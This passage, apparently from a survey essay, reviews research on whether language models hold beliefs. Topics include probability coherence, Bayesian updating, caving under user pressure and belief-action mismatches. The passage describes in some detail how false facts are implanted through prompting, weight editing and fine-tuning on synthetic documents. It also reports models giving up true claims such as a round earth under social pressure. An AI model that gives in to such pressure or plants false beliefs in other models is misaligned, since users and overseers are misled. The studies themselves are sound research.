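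Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions in language models' moral advice. In one of their four scenarios, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three moral theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. They gave these 36 prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and collected 108 responses. AI agents and human annotators then translated the responses into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers compared each model's three responses to the same scenario under the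 same theory, two at a time.

Of the 36 pairs under each theory, 9 conflicted under deontology (25%), 7 under utilitarianism (19%) and 3 under virtue ethics (8%). The study reports higher averages for the last two, 22% and 14%, but these don't follow from its tables. Conflicts were most frequent in the deontological questions about the dementia patient, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted (78%). The deontological questions about two of the other scenarios produced no conflicts.

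These rates probably overstate the inconsistency, because the questions differ in meaning. One describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. One of the conflicts that Nokhiz and colleagues work through in detail also isn't a contradiction, since a thoughtful person could give both answers. Llama wrote in one response that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm.

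A scenario about library funding is a better candidate for inconsistency. In one response, Llama called it morally correct to give the money to small rural branches. In another, it said that funding the busiest branches could be morally justifiable. But Llama had read in one question that rural residents had no alternatives, and in the other that the busy branches would become overwhelmed. A human adviser who heard only one of these facts at a time might also give different answers.

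### Probabilities that fit together

Suppose that a model answers three questions in separate conversations. It gives a probability of 0.7 that the museum is closed on Mondays ($A$), 0.9 that the museum café is closed on Mondays *if* the museum is ($B$ given $A$), and 0.4 that both are closed. The rules of probability require the last number to be the product of the other two:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

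The model's 0.4 is 0.23 lower than its other two answers imply. This shows that the three numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is mistaken. The 0.4 would fit if $P(A)$ were about 0.44 or $P(B \mid A)$ were about 0.57.

The gap leaves the model open to a Dutch book of three bets, all at its own prices:

- The model pays $0.63 for a ticket worth $0.90 if the museum is closed.
- It pays $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if the café is closed as well, with its money back if the museum is open.
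- It sells, for $0.40, a ticket worth $1 if both are closed.

The model has now spent $1.13 more than it has received. If both places are closed, it collects $1.90 and pays out $1. If only the museum is closed, it collects $0.90, and if the museum is open, it gets a refund of $0.90. In every case it gets back $0.90 overall, so it loses $0.23.

Noise is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.23. If each of the three numbers varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, roughly a third of its observed size. It is more plausible that the model reversed the conditional question and gave 0.9 as the probability that the *museum* is closed if the café is. In that case, its three numbers would be coherent and would imply a probability of about 0.44 that the café is closed.

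People make mistakes of this kind too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people sometimes rate "A and B" as likelier than A alone, an error that the model in the example avoids. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments often violate identities from probability theory, and that they deviate systematically, as people's do. When they asked models for the same judgment repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible, which is also true of people. Zhu and Griffiths connect this to the Bayesian Sampler, a psychological theory on which people judge how likely something is by bringing a few cases to mind and then adjusting the result towards the middle. If something similar happens in language models, this kind of incoherence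 is a poor reason to deny that they have beliefs.

Newer models still differ widely. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which says how the probability of $B$ depends on whether $A$ is true:

$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If the museum has a 0.7 chance of being closed, and the café has a 0.9 chance of being closed when the museum is closed and a 0.1 chance when it is open, the café's overall chance of being closed should be 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models. Persistent incoherence occurred on particular items, which random noise wouldn't explain. It was unrelated to how long the models reasoned, and it was a sign that they were wrong about the facts.

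All these tests rely on the numbers a model reports. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead used probes to read probabilities from the internal activations of 12 fine-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For each statement, the probe gave separate probabilities that it was true, false or neither, as with a claim about an invented city. The researchers then probed conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P" and checked whether the probabilities for x, P and the conditional could all belong to one coherent system.

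In every combination of model and topic, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. This measure doesn't distinguish tiny violations from huge ones, so Dies and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. The typical distance was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. By a similar calculation, the three numbers in the café example are about 9 points from coherence.

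The models come fairly close to coherence, though the figures depend on the method. Dies and colleagues use a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, and another logic would set a different standard for coherence. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probe rather than the model, since a simpler type of probe gave larger departures.

### Changing a credence in the light of evidence

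Hofweber and colleagues doubted that norms for changing beliefs apply to language models, because it is unclear what a model's evidence would be. Experimenters can put the evidence in the prompt and compare the model's new credence with the one that Bayes' rule requires:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 in the hypothesis $h$ that the museum is closed today, and then a visitor provides the evidence $e$ that the lights are on. The model assigns $e$ a probability of 0.2 if the museum is closed and 0.9 if it is open. Its new credence in $h$ should be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 0.34.

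Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, treat a model as a rule for processing information and compare several ways of getting it to update on evidence. They measure how far each update departs from Bayes' rule, which they call the *information processing gap*. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if most closed museums in fact leave their lights on, a model that calculates perfectly from its figure of 0.2 will do worse than one that largely ignores the lights.

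This is compatible with Joyce's proof about accuracy. He showed only that *some* coherent alternative is more accurate, and it needn't be the one a model reaches by applying Bayes' rule to its own mistaken figures. A departure from Bayes' rule could therefore mean that a model has no settled view, or that it has better information than its reported probabilities reflect.

The departures can also hurt performance. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) had models gather evidence step by step in two environments, one called 20Q. Without reasoning text, the models didn't update accurately in either environment, whatever their family or release year, and their probabilities didn't stay consistent with one another. They ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would.

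Larger models seem to update more consistently with Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between this consistency and the logarithm of a model's parameter count. More capable models also did better. By contrast, a 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other consistency measures.

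Comparisons with people have given mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a scenario about whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse, and compared their answers with human data from 2019. Both the models and the people came close to the Bayesian answer, but the order of the probability questions affected the models more. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, cites earlier work in which models' updates departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did. These findings come from different tasks and models, so they don't establish that models are generally better or worse than people at Bayesian reasoning.

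### Answers under challenge

A user who disputes an answer may offer evidence or merely apply pressure, and a committed believer should respond much more to the evidence.

Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to reconsider their answers to several sets of questions. On 187 questions about causation, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after the prompt "Please think again carefully". It kept 98% when the researchers first asked how confident it was and then said that they always ask for a double-check. Since the questions were the same, much of the switching was probably a response to the suggestion that the first answer was wrong. Versions of GPT-4 also differed. On a set of questions about logical fallacies, the March 2023 version changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%. GPT-4o claimed 100% confidence in every answer in that set, including those it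 changed, though its accuracy was far lower, so a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how firmly it will hold an answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether models respond to disagreement as much as they should. Most of their results come from Google's Gemma 3 12B. They gave it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. This other model didn't exist, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or hid it. Researchers couldn't hide a person's first answer in this way, because the person would remember it.

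The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the earlier answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Seeing its earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although it gave the model no new information about the city. To check that the model wasn't just copying the displayed answer, the researchers gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two, and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had really given.

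The model also overreacted to disagreement. If it is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 56% by Bayes' rule. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden, which in this example would lower it to about 27%. Agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even an adviser no better than chance, whose advice carries no information, changed the model's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. GPT-4o showed both biases. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers it could see, though the researchers couldn't access its confidence.

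These results fit a model that has some commitments but not firm beliefs. The model's confidence predicted whether it would change its answer, and it followed more accurate advisers more often, as we would expect if it had beliefs. But how likely it was to keep an answer also depended on whether that answer was displayed.

Dies and colleagues asked whether a belief's place among other beliefs predicts how well it holds up. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, though it looks just as strong on its own. The *graded stability* of a belief $P$ is the share of the other propositions $x$ that the model doesn't disbelieve for which $P$ stays above the model's threshold for belief, $t$, given $x$:

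$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of all such } x}$$

A belief that survives 88 out of 100 such propositions has a stability of 0.88, which was the typical average for cities. The figures for medicines and word meanings were 0.71 and 0.74. The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the less stable beliefs changed more on average. But the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03 in probability, and in 24 of the combinations the margin of error included zero. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Dies and colleagues point out that stability isn't always good, since a false belief that resists all counterevidence is very stable.

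Sokol and colleagues put models under much heavier pressure. They chose propositions that many other beliefs depend on, which they call *core beliefs*: the earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, and 2+2=4. They added a less central one, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In each conversation, the user denied one of these propositions, the model objected, and the user kept pushing without offering evidence about the proposition itself. In some messages, the user appealed to friendship and trust. In others, the user argued that the model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it.

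Every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment on at least one path. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model said that the earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these social appeals but eventually gave in to the philosophical arguments.

The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because one capitulation in five runs was enough to count, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave in. They also adapted their prompts until they found ones that worked. They say in one place that each conversation stopped when the model gave in and in another that it always ran for 20 turns. The discrepancy matters because a model that says the earth is flat and then corrects itself in the next message is more firmly committed to its original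 answer than one that never does. They didn't test people, some of whom might also agree with a persistent stranger to end the conversation.

Pretence is another possible explanation. After GPT-4o accepted that the earth was flat, it described horizons as boundaries and the sun as circling overhead like a lamp. A model might draw out such consequences because it had formed a new belief or because it was telling a story. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they couldn't exclude pretence that the model didn't announce. They suggest probing whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives in.

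People who can't answer a clever argument that they don't know that 2+2=4 can admit that they have no answer and still believe that 2+2=4. According to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models did this when they gave in. They defended each proposition until they ran out of rebuttals, then abandoned it. This is some evidence that these propositions weren't core beliefs for the models, but it doesn't show that they weren't beliefs at all, since people give up many of their ordinary beliefs when they lose an argument.

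## Implanted facts as a test of repetition against belief

Consistency tests are hard to interpret when they use ordinary facts, because a model may have inferred one answer from another, or both may have appeared together in its pretraining data, as with closed museums and closed cafés. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by *implanting* a fact, which means getting a model to accept a claim, usually a false one, that it would otherwise reject. Suppose they implant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when most recipes say 350°F. They know which claim they implanted and how the model answered before. If the model then writes a program that heats an oven to 450°F for a cake, it probably didn't copy the number from an ordinary recipe.

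Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to test whether models believe implanted facts or merely repeat them. They measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly (generality), whether it keeps to the fact when it scrutinises its own answer or someone argues against it (robustness), and whether its activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

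### Three ways to implant a fact

The study used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility. Two of the grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. |
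| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed. |

For each fact, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world where that fact is true. They then used three methods to try to implant the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a fine-tuned model from Meta.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions to make the false fact as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the set that worked best.

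Direct editing changes a small part of the model's weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats one layer of the network somewhat like a lookup table, in which the subject of a sentence retrieves what the model has stored about it. An edit makes "the optimal temperature for cake baking" retrieve 450°F instead of 350°F, and a mathematical constraint limits the effect on other stored facts. Each edit covers only one short sentence, so the researchers had to break every description into many edits.

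In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and researchers train the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

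### Baking at 450°F

A direct question about the right oven temperature is the least informative test, because a model could pass it by repeating one sentence. The researchers therefore also asked the model to write code for a smart oven. The model has to choose a temperature for the code without being asked what it believes about cakes, much as the museum assistant has to choose a date.

Another question was about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. Someone who believed the 450°F claim would plan for hotter ovens. The most distant test was to estimate roughly what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Baking temperature affects this spending indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner and bakeries spend more on replacing them. In an example that Slocum and colleagues published, a model trained on the documents used the claim in its estimate.

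They also implanted the claim in Qwen3-32B, which writes reasoning text before it answers. In one example, the model described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F. In tests with six implanted facts, making the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on how often it accepted them. It switched between accepting and rejecting a fact partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

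The overall results for the 24 facts differed sharply between methods:

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as oven code | Usually uses the claim, except egregious ones | Mostly fails to use it | Usually uses the claim, except egregious ones |
| Indirect questions and estimates | Often uses the claim | Mostly fails to use it | Often uses the claim |
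| Being told that it learned something false | Often drops the claim | Does not hold up | Usually keeps the claim |
| Four rounds of debate with another model | Often drops the claim | Does not hold up | Usually keeps the claim, except some egregious ones |

The evidence from inside the model was mixed. A standard truth probe classified most claims implanted by prompting or documents as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and it detected most of the falsehoods. But among the claims implanted with documents, it missed all the events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it.

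One weakness of the design is that the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well discuss bakery safety or maintenance. In that case, a model could pass the indirect tests by repeating what the documents say. When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. They conclude that variety helps a model integrate the claim with what it already knows. But varied documents may also state more of the claim's consequences. One could separate these explanations by removing every document that touches on a tested topic and retraining the model.

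The documents were all in English, but the models accepted the implanted claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This is some evidence against mere repetition. A model that had only memorised English sentences would not do this, so these models seem to have stored something closer to a proposition.

### Using a claim without believing it

The prompted models drew consequences from false claims and acted on them in practical tasks, but probably didn't believe them. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but the implanted claim was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. When researchers told the models that they had recently learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe", the prompted model said that the amendment had failed.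 The model trained on documents repeated that it had passed with 52% of the vote.

This doesn't by itself show which result the prompted model believed, since it may just have followed the newer instruction. But in another test it said that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, so it still had access to the true result. Similarly, an accountant can work out next year's budget on the assumption that the rent will double, and even set money aside, without believing that it will. Drawing consequences from a proposition and acting on it are therefore not enough for belief. On the thick notion, belief also requires representing the proposition as true.

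Models trained on documents might be pretending too. To test this, Slocum and colleagues compared them with a model openly instructed to pretend. The instructed model did well on ordinary questions but often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, it went along with the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff much less often than the models trained on documents did. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model are in different states, though training could in principle produce a pretence that a model keeps up even when it causes harm.

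Direct editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim and missed the rest. One of the invented facts was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Asked whether finance students should take courses in psychology, the other two models recommended them and cited this discovery. The edited model gave general arguments for both sides and didn't mention it. Part of the explanation may be that AlphaEdit links single subjects to single objects, and a long story doesn't divide neatly into such links. These results are therefore better evidence about this way of editing than about whether a small change to the weights could ever produce a belief. When the researchers restricted document training to the smallest type of update available and repeated it ten times, it implanted claims well.

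A model trained on documents stating an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and the claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law. The request implies that the text contains an error, but this can't be the whole explanation. Given the same kind of request about the Kansas vote, the model trained on that claim questioned when an abortion ban had come into force and still concluded that the amendment had passed.

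This could be fragmentation, where the new law is available for solving problems and the old one for spotting errors. Only further checking tasks, such as marking a student's homework, could distinguish fragmentation from two separate habits. Someone with a thick view of belief might reasonably say that this model doesn't fully believe either law.

How the models came to accept the claims also matters on some accounts of belief. The researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. It also made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. People sometimes remember a claim and forget the warning that came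 with it, but they usually give some weight to its source. If belief requires responding to evidence roughly as people do, the training looks more like conditioning than persuasion, though this doesn't matter if belief depends only on what a state does once it exists.

### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts. Before each document, a marked part of the prompt stated the fact it was about. They then put false facts the model had not seen in training in the same part of the prompt and asked it ordinary questions.

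A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning text. By this standard, the original model believed 9% of the new facts on simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, the trained model still abandoned the facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

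The rule about sources is stricter than ordinary belief requires, since naming the source of something one has just learned is no sign of disbelief. A clerk who says, "According to the sign, we're closed on Mondays," usually believes the sign. The rule's strictness may matter for claims about events after the model's cutoff. These were among the easiest claims to implant in the study by Slocum and colleagues, but the model in this study did comparatively badly on them, largely because the events were new to it and it attributed the claims to the prompt.

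The two researchers then trained the model with a reward for not mentioning the prompt. This raised its score, but they warn that training a model on a version of the test makes the test harder to trust. They also looked inside the model for words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered, and found that it treated false facts in the prompt much like true ones.

They also found that models given ordinary document training on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the new method preserved most of this ability. A model that accepts one claim after document training may therefore have become more likely to accept false claims in general. The recipe and the model differed from those in the earlier study, so it isn't clear how far this finding applies to the Llama results. Testing each trained model on unrelated falsehoods would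 help to settle this.

### Which other beliefs should change?

Early research on knowledge editing mostly checked whether a model repeated the new fact when asked directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues took this approach in 2022, when they changed single facts in a GPT model. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues studied the "ripple effects" of an edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, it should usually give them new grandparents too. Such tests require researchers to know which other answers should change, and often they don't.

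The inverse-cube law shows why. For planets on circular orbits, the time $T$ that a planet takes to go round the sun depends on its distance $r$ from the sun:

$$T \propto r^{3/2} \ \text{(inverse-square law)} \qquad\qquad T \propto r^{2} \ \text{(inverse-cube law)}$$

Neptune is about 30 times as far from the sun as the earth is. If the earth's year stays the same, Neptune's should last about 164 earth years under the true law and 900 under the false one. Astronomers observe about 165. Someone who believed the false law could reject the observations, or accept them and conclude that Neptune is only about 13 times as far from the sun as the earth is, or that some unknown force speeds it up. Logic alone doesn't decide between these options. So if a model still gives Neptune's year as 165 earth years, it may not have applied the implanted law, or it may have adjusted something else, such as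 Neptune's distance, to fit the law.

Peter Hase, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues made this a central problem in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024). They point out that editing a model is a kind of belief revision, and that philosophers have spent decades looking for a simple account of how to revise beliefs, without success. The right revision depends on what else someone believes and how strongly. To get a clear standard, they constructed a partly artificial set of facts for which they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude after each edit. Language models fell short of that standard. The method is harder to apply to ordinary facts about cakes or gravity, which have no agreed probabilities.

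Slocum and colleagues deal with the problem by implanting a detailed story instead of a bare sentence. The story can specify, for instance, whether the earth's year changes under the new law. This makes the answers easier to score, but it also makes the test less demanding, because the model has fewer consequences to work out for itself.

### The judge and the standard

Claude 4 Sonnet graded each answer by whether it fitted the false claim or the true fact. For direct questions, the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. For indirect questions, Claude was usually told to count an answer that didn't mention the false claim as support for the truth. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers use 450°F (the false claim), 10 use 350°F (the true fact) and 60 give no temperature. The model's rate of accepting the false claim is 75% if the 60 are discarded, but 30% if they count as support for the truth.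 Scores on the two kinds of question therefore can't be compared directly, though comparing methods on the same question is safer.

A judge may also mistake mentioning a claim for using it. The researchers asked for an estimate of how much tuition money certain universities earn from courses that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the invented discovery about traders and estimated $23 million. The edited model did not mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The model trained on documents cited it and estimated about $66 million. These are single answers, and the totals depend on many other guesses, but the prompted model's citation seems to have made little difference to its result. The judge, Claude, had instructions to look for specific false details in the answers, so it could count such a citation as evidence of belief. A better test would be to request the estimate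 many times, with and without the implanted claim, and compare the numbers.

A more basic objection is that belief depth compares an implanted fact with the model's ordinary knowledge, which nobody has shown to be belief. If the original model never *believed* that cakes bake at 350°F, making it treat 450°F in exactly the same way wouldn't give it a belief either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that checking whether training has implanted a belief takes essentially the same techniques as checking whether an untouched model has one. Researchers can't tell what the model believes just from knowing what went into the documents.

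The objection affects the three measures differently. Similar activations are evidence of belief only if the model believes the facts used for comparison. But a model that writes oven code or works out a maintenance budget is acting on a claim or reasoning from it, whether or not it believes those facts. Anyone who thinks these abilities matter for belief can count them as evidence without the comparison.

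Robustness falls in between, because it isn't obvious how firmly a believer should hold on to a belief. When the researchers gave the trained models fictional search results that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often gave it up. But the original model was just as easily swayed, often abandoning the truth when shown search results that supported the false claim.

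## Acting on a belief

If a man says the ice on a lake is thick enough to walk on but goes around it instead, his companions will doubt that he believes it. For a similar reason, writing 450°F into a program for an oven seemed better evidence of belief than repeating the number in conversation. In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey turned this everyday idea into a way of measuring belief.

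### Measuring belief by choice

Ramsey imagined standing at a crossroads. He thinks one of the roads is probably right, and he can see someone across the fields who could tell him. Whether he walks over to ask depends on how far away the person is, how bad it would be to take the wrong road, and how confident he is. Let $r$ be the value to him of taking the right road, $w$ the value of taking the wrong one, $f$ the cost of the walk, and $p$ his credence that he has picked the right road. If he doesn't ask, he can expect $pr + (1-p)w$. If he asks, he gets $r - f$. The longest walk he would accept makes these equal, which gives:

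$$p = 1 - \frac{f}{r - w}$$

Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would walk at most 15 minutes to ask. His credence is then 1 − 15/60, or 0.75, although he has never put a number on it.

The calculation depends on what Ramsey wants. Someone who enjoys crossing fields would walk further with the same credence. Similarly, an assistant that books a museum visit for a Monday may not believe the museum is closed that day, or it may believe this and want the visitor to make a wasted trip. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour makes sense if one attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. An observer therefore has to assume some standard of rationality to learn anything about an agent's beliefs from its choices.

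Ramsey's own solution was to start with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must be one half, however much she prefers tea, because otherwise she would want the tea to go with the more likely result. We can then use her bets on this coin to measure how strong her various preferences are, and use those strengths to work out her other credences. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem, that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough acts *as if* they assigned probabilities to the possible states of the world and values to the outcomes, and chose whatever had the highest expected value.

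### When conduct and avowal disagree

People are often less coherent than this. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks around a new class, the Black students never seem bright to her. If one of them makes an insightful remark, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it. The same thing happens when she helps hire an office manager. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply that Juliet believes all races are equally intelligent, or that she doesn't, because she has many of the dispositions typical of that belief and lacks many others.

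Gendler describes a visitor who trembles as she steps onto the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway high above the canyon. Her choice to walk out is good evidence that she believes the glass will hold, since she wouldn't have bought a ticket if she thought there was a real chance of falling. Gendler attributes the trembling to an automatic alief. Juliet's case is harder because her reactions affect decisions she makes for a purpose, such as whom to hire.

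*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which pairs questions about opinions, values or theoretical knowledge with questions about what to do in a particular situation. One pair concerns the opinion that all children should have to complete their education before they start work. The matching question casts the model as a career counsellor and asks whether it would encourage a struggling student to finish school or guide him towards training that leads to an early job. The study found that models' answers to the paired questions were often inconsistent.

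But this example is weak evidence about belief. A counsellor can think the law should keep children in school and still help one unhappy student find training. The opinion is also about what ought to happen, so we can't infer from it what this student will do or what would be good for him. A clearer test needs a factual belief, a stated aim, and a choice that follows from the two.

### Is producing text an action?

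The counsellor's "deed" was a sentence, which raises the question of whether a language model ever acts. A pretrained model may continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If a user asks an *agent*, a model connected to tools, to book a trip to see the tower, the agent may write "Paris" as the destination, and a program then buys the ticket. The model computes both outputs in the same way.

Unlike the first output, the second sends someone to Paris, but this depends on the program as much as on the model. If an engineer disconnects the booking system, the model writes the same request and nobody travels. It would be odd if the model's beliefs depended on whether the system was connected.

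The more important difference is that the booking serves an aim. Paris is a good destination only for someone who wants to see the tower, whereas "Paris" completes the sentence well whatever anyone wants. If the user asks for a weekend far from the tower's crowds, an agent with the same belief should book a different city. Researchers can therefore change either the aim or the belief, keep the other fixed, and check whether the choice changes accordingly. With the bare completion, they can vary only the text.

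A chat assistant's answer to a question falls somewhere between assertion and action. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, count a model's final answer as its action. They might tell a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital. Writing "Paris" and writing "New York" would be different actions. This definition works for studying how models arrive at answers, but it makes acting on a belief almost the same as asserting it. Most studies of models' decisions go further by giving the model a situation and an aim and having it write which option it would choose, though usually no program carries out the choice.

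### Three forms of one decision

To find a mismatch between a belief and a choice, researchers have to know which choice the belief recommends. The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder make this precise in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. One of their tasks is to decide whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. If $p$ is the probability that the patient has it, the following instructions all recommend the same choice:

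- Screen the patient if $p$ is at least 1/3.
- Screen or don't screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. Not screening has an expected cost of $2p$ and screening has one of $1-p$, so screening is cheaper when $2p > 1-p$, which means when $p > 1/3$.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is $2p - (1-p)$, or $3p - 1$, which is positive when $p > 1/3$.

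A bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1 has a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder used bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points, with thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

A model that puts the patient's risk at 40% should therefore both screen and bet. If it screens but declines the bet, it might be risk-averse, so the mismatch doesn't prove that it lacks a belief about the patient. Or the word "bet" might make it decline regardless of the numbers. A single pair of answers can't distinguish these explanations.

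### Confidence and bets

Some of the worst mismatches come from a study of betting. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Llama model. They measured each model's confidence on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They either asked the model to state its confidence in words or used the probabilities of the answers "T" and "F". Then they told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

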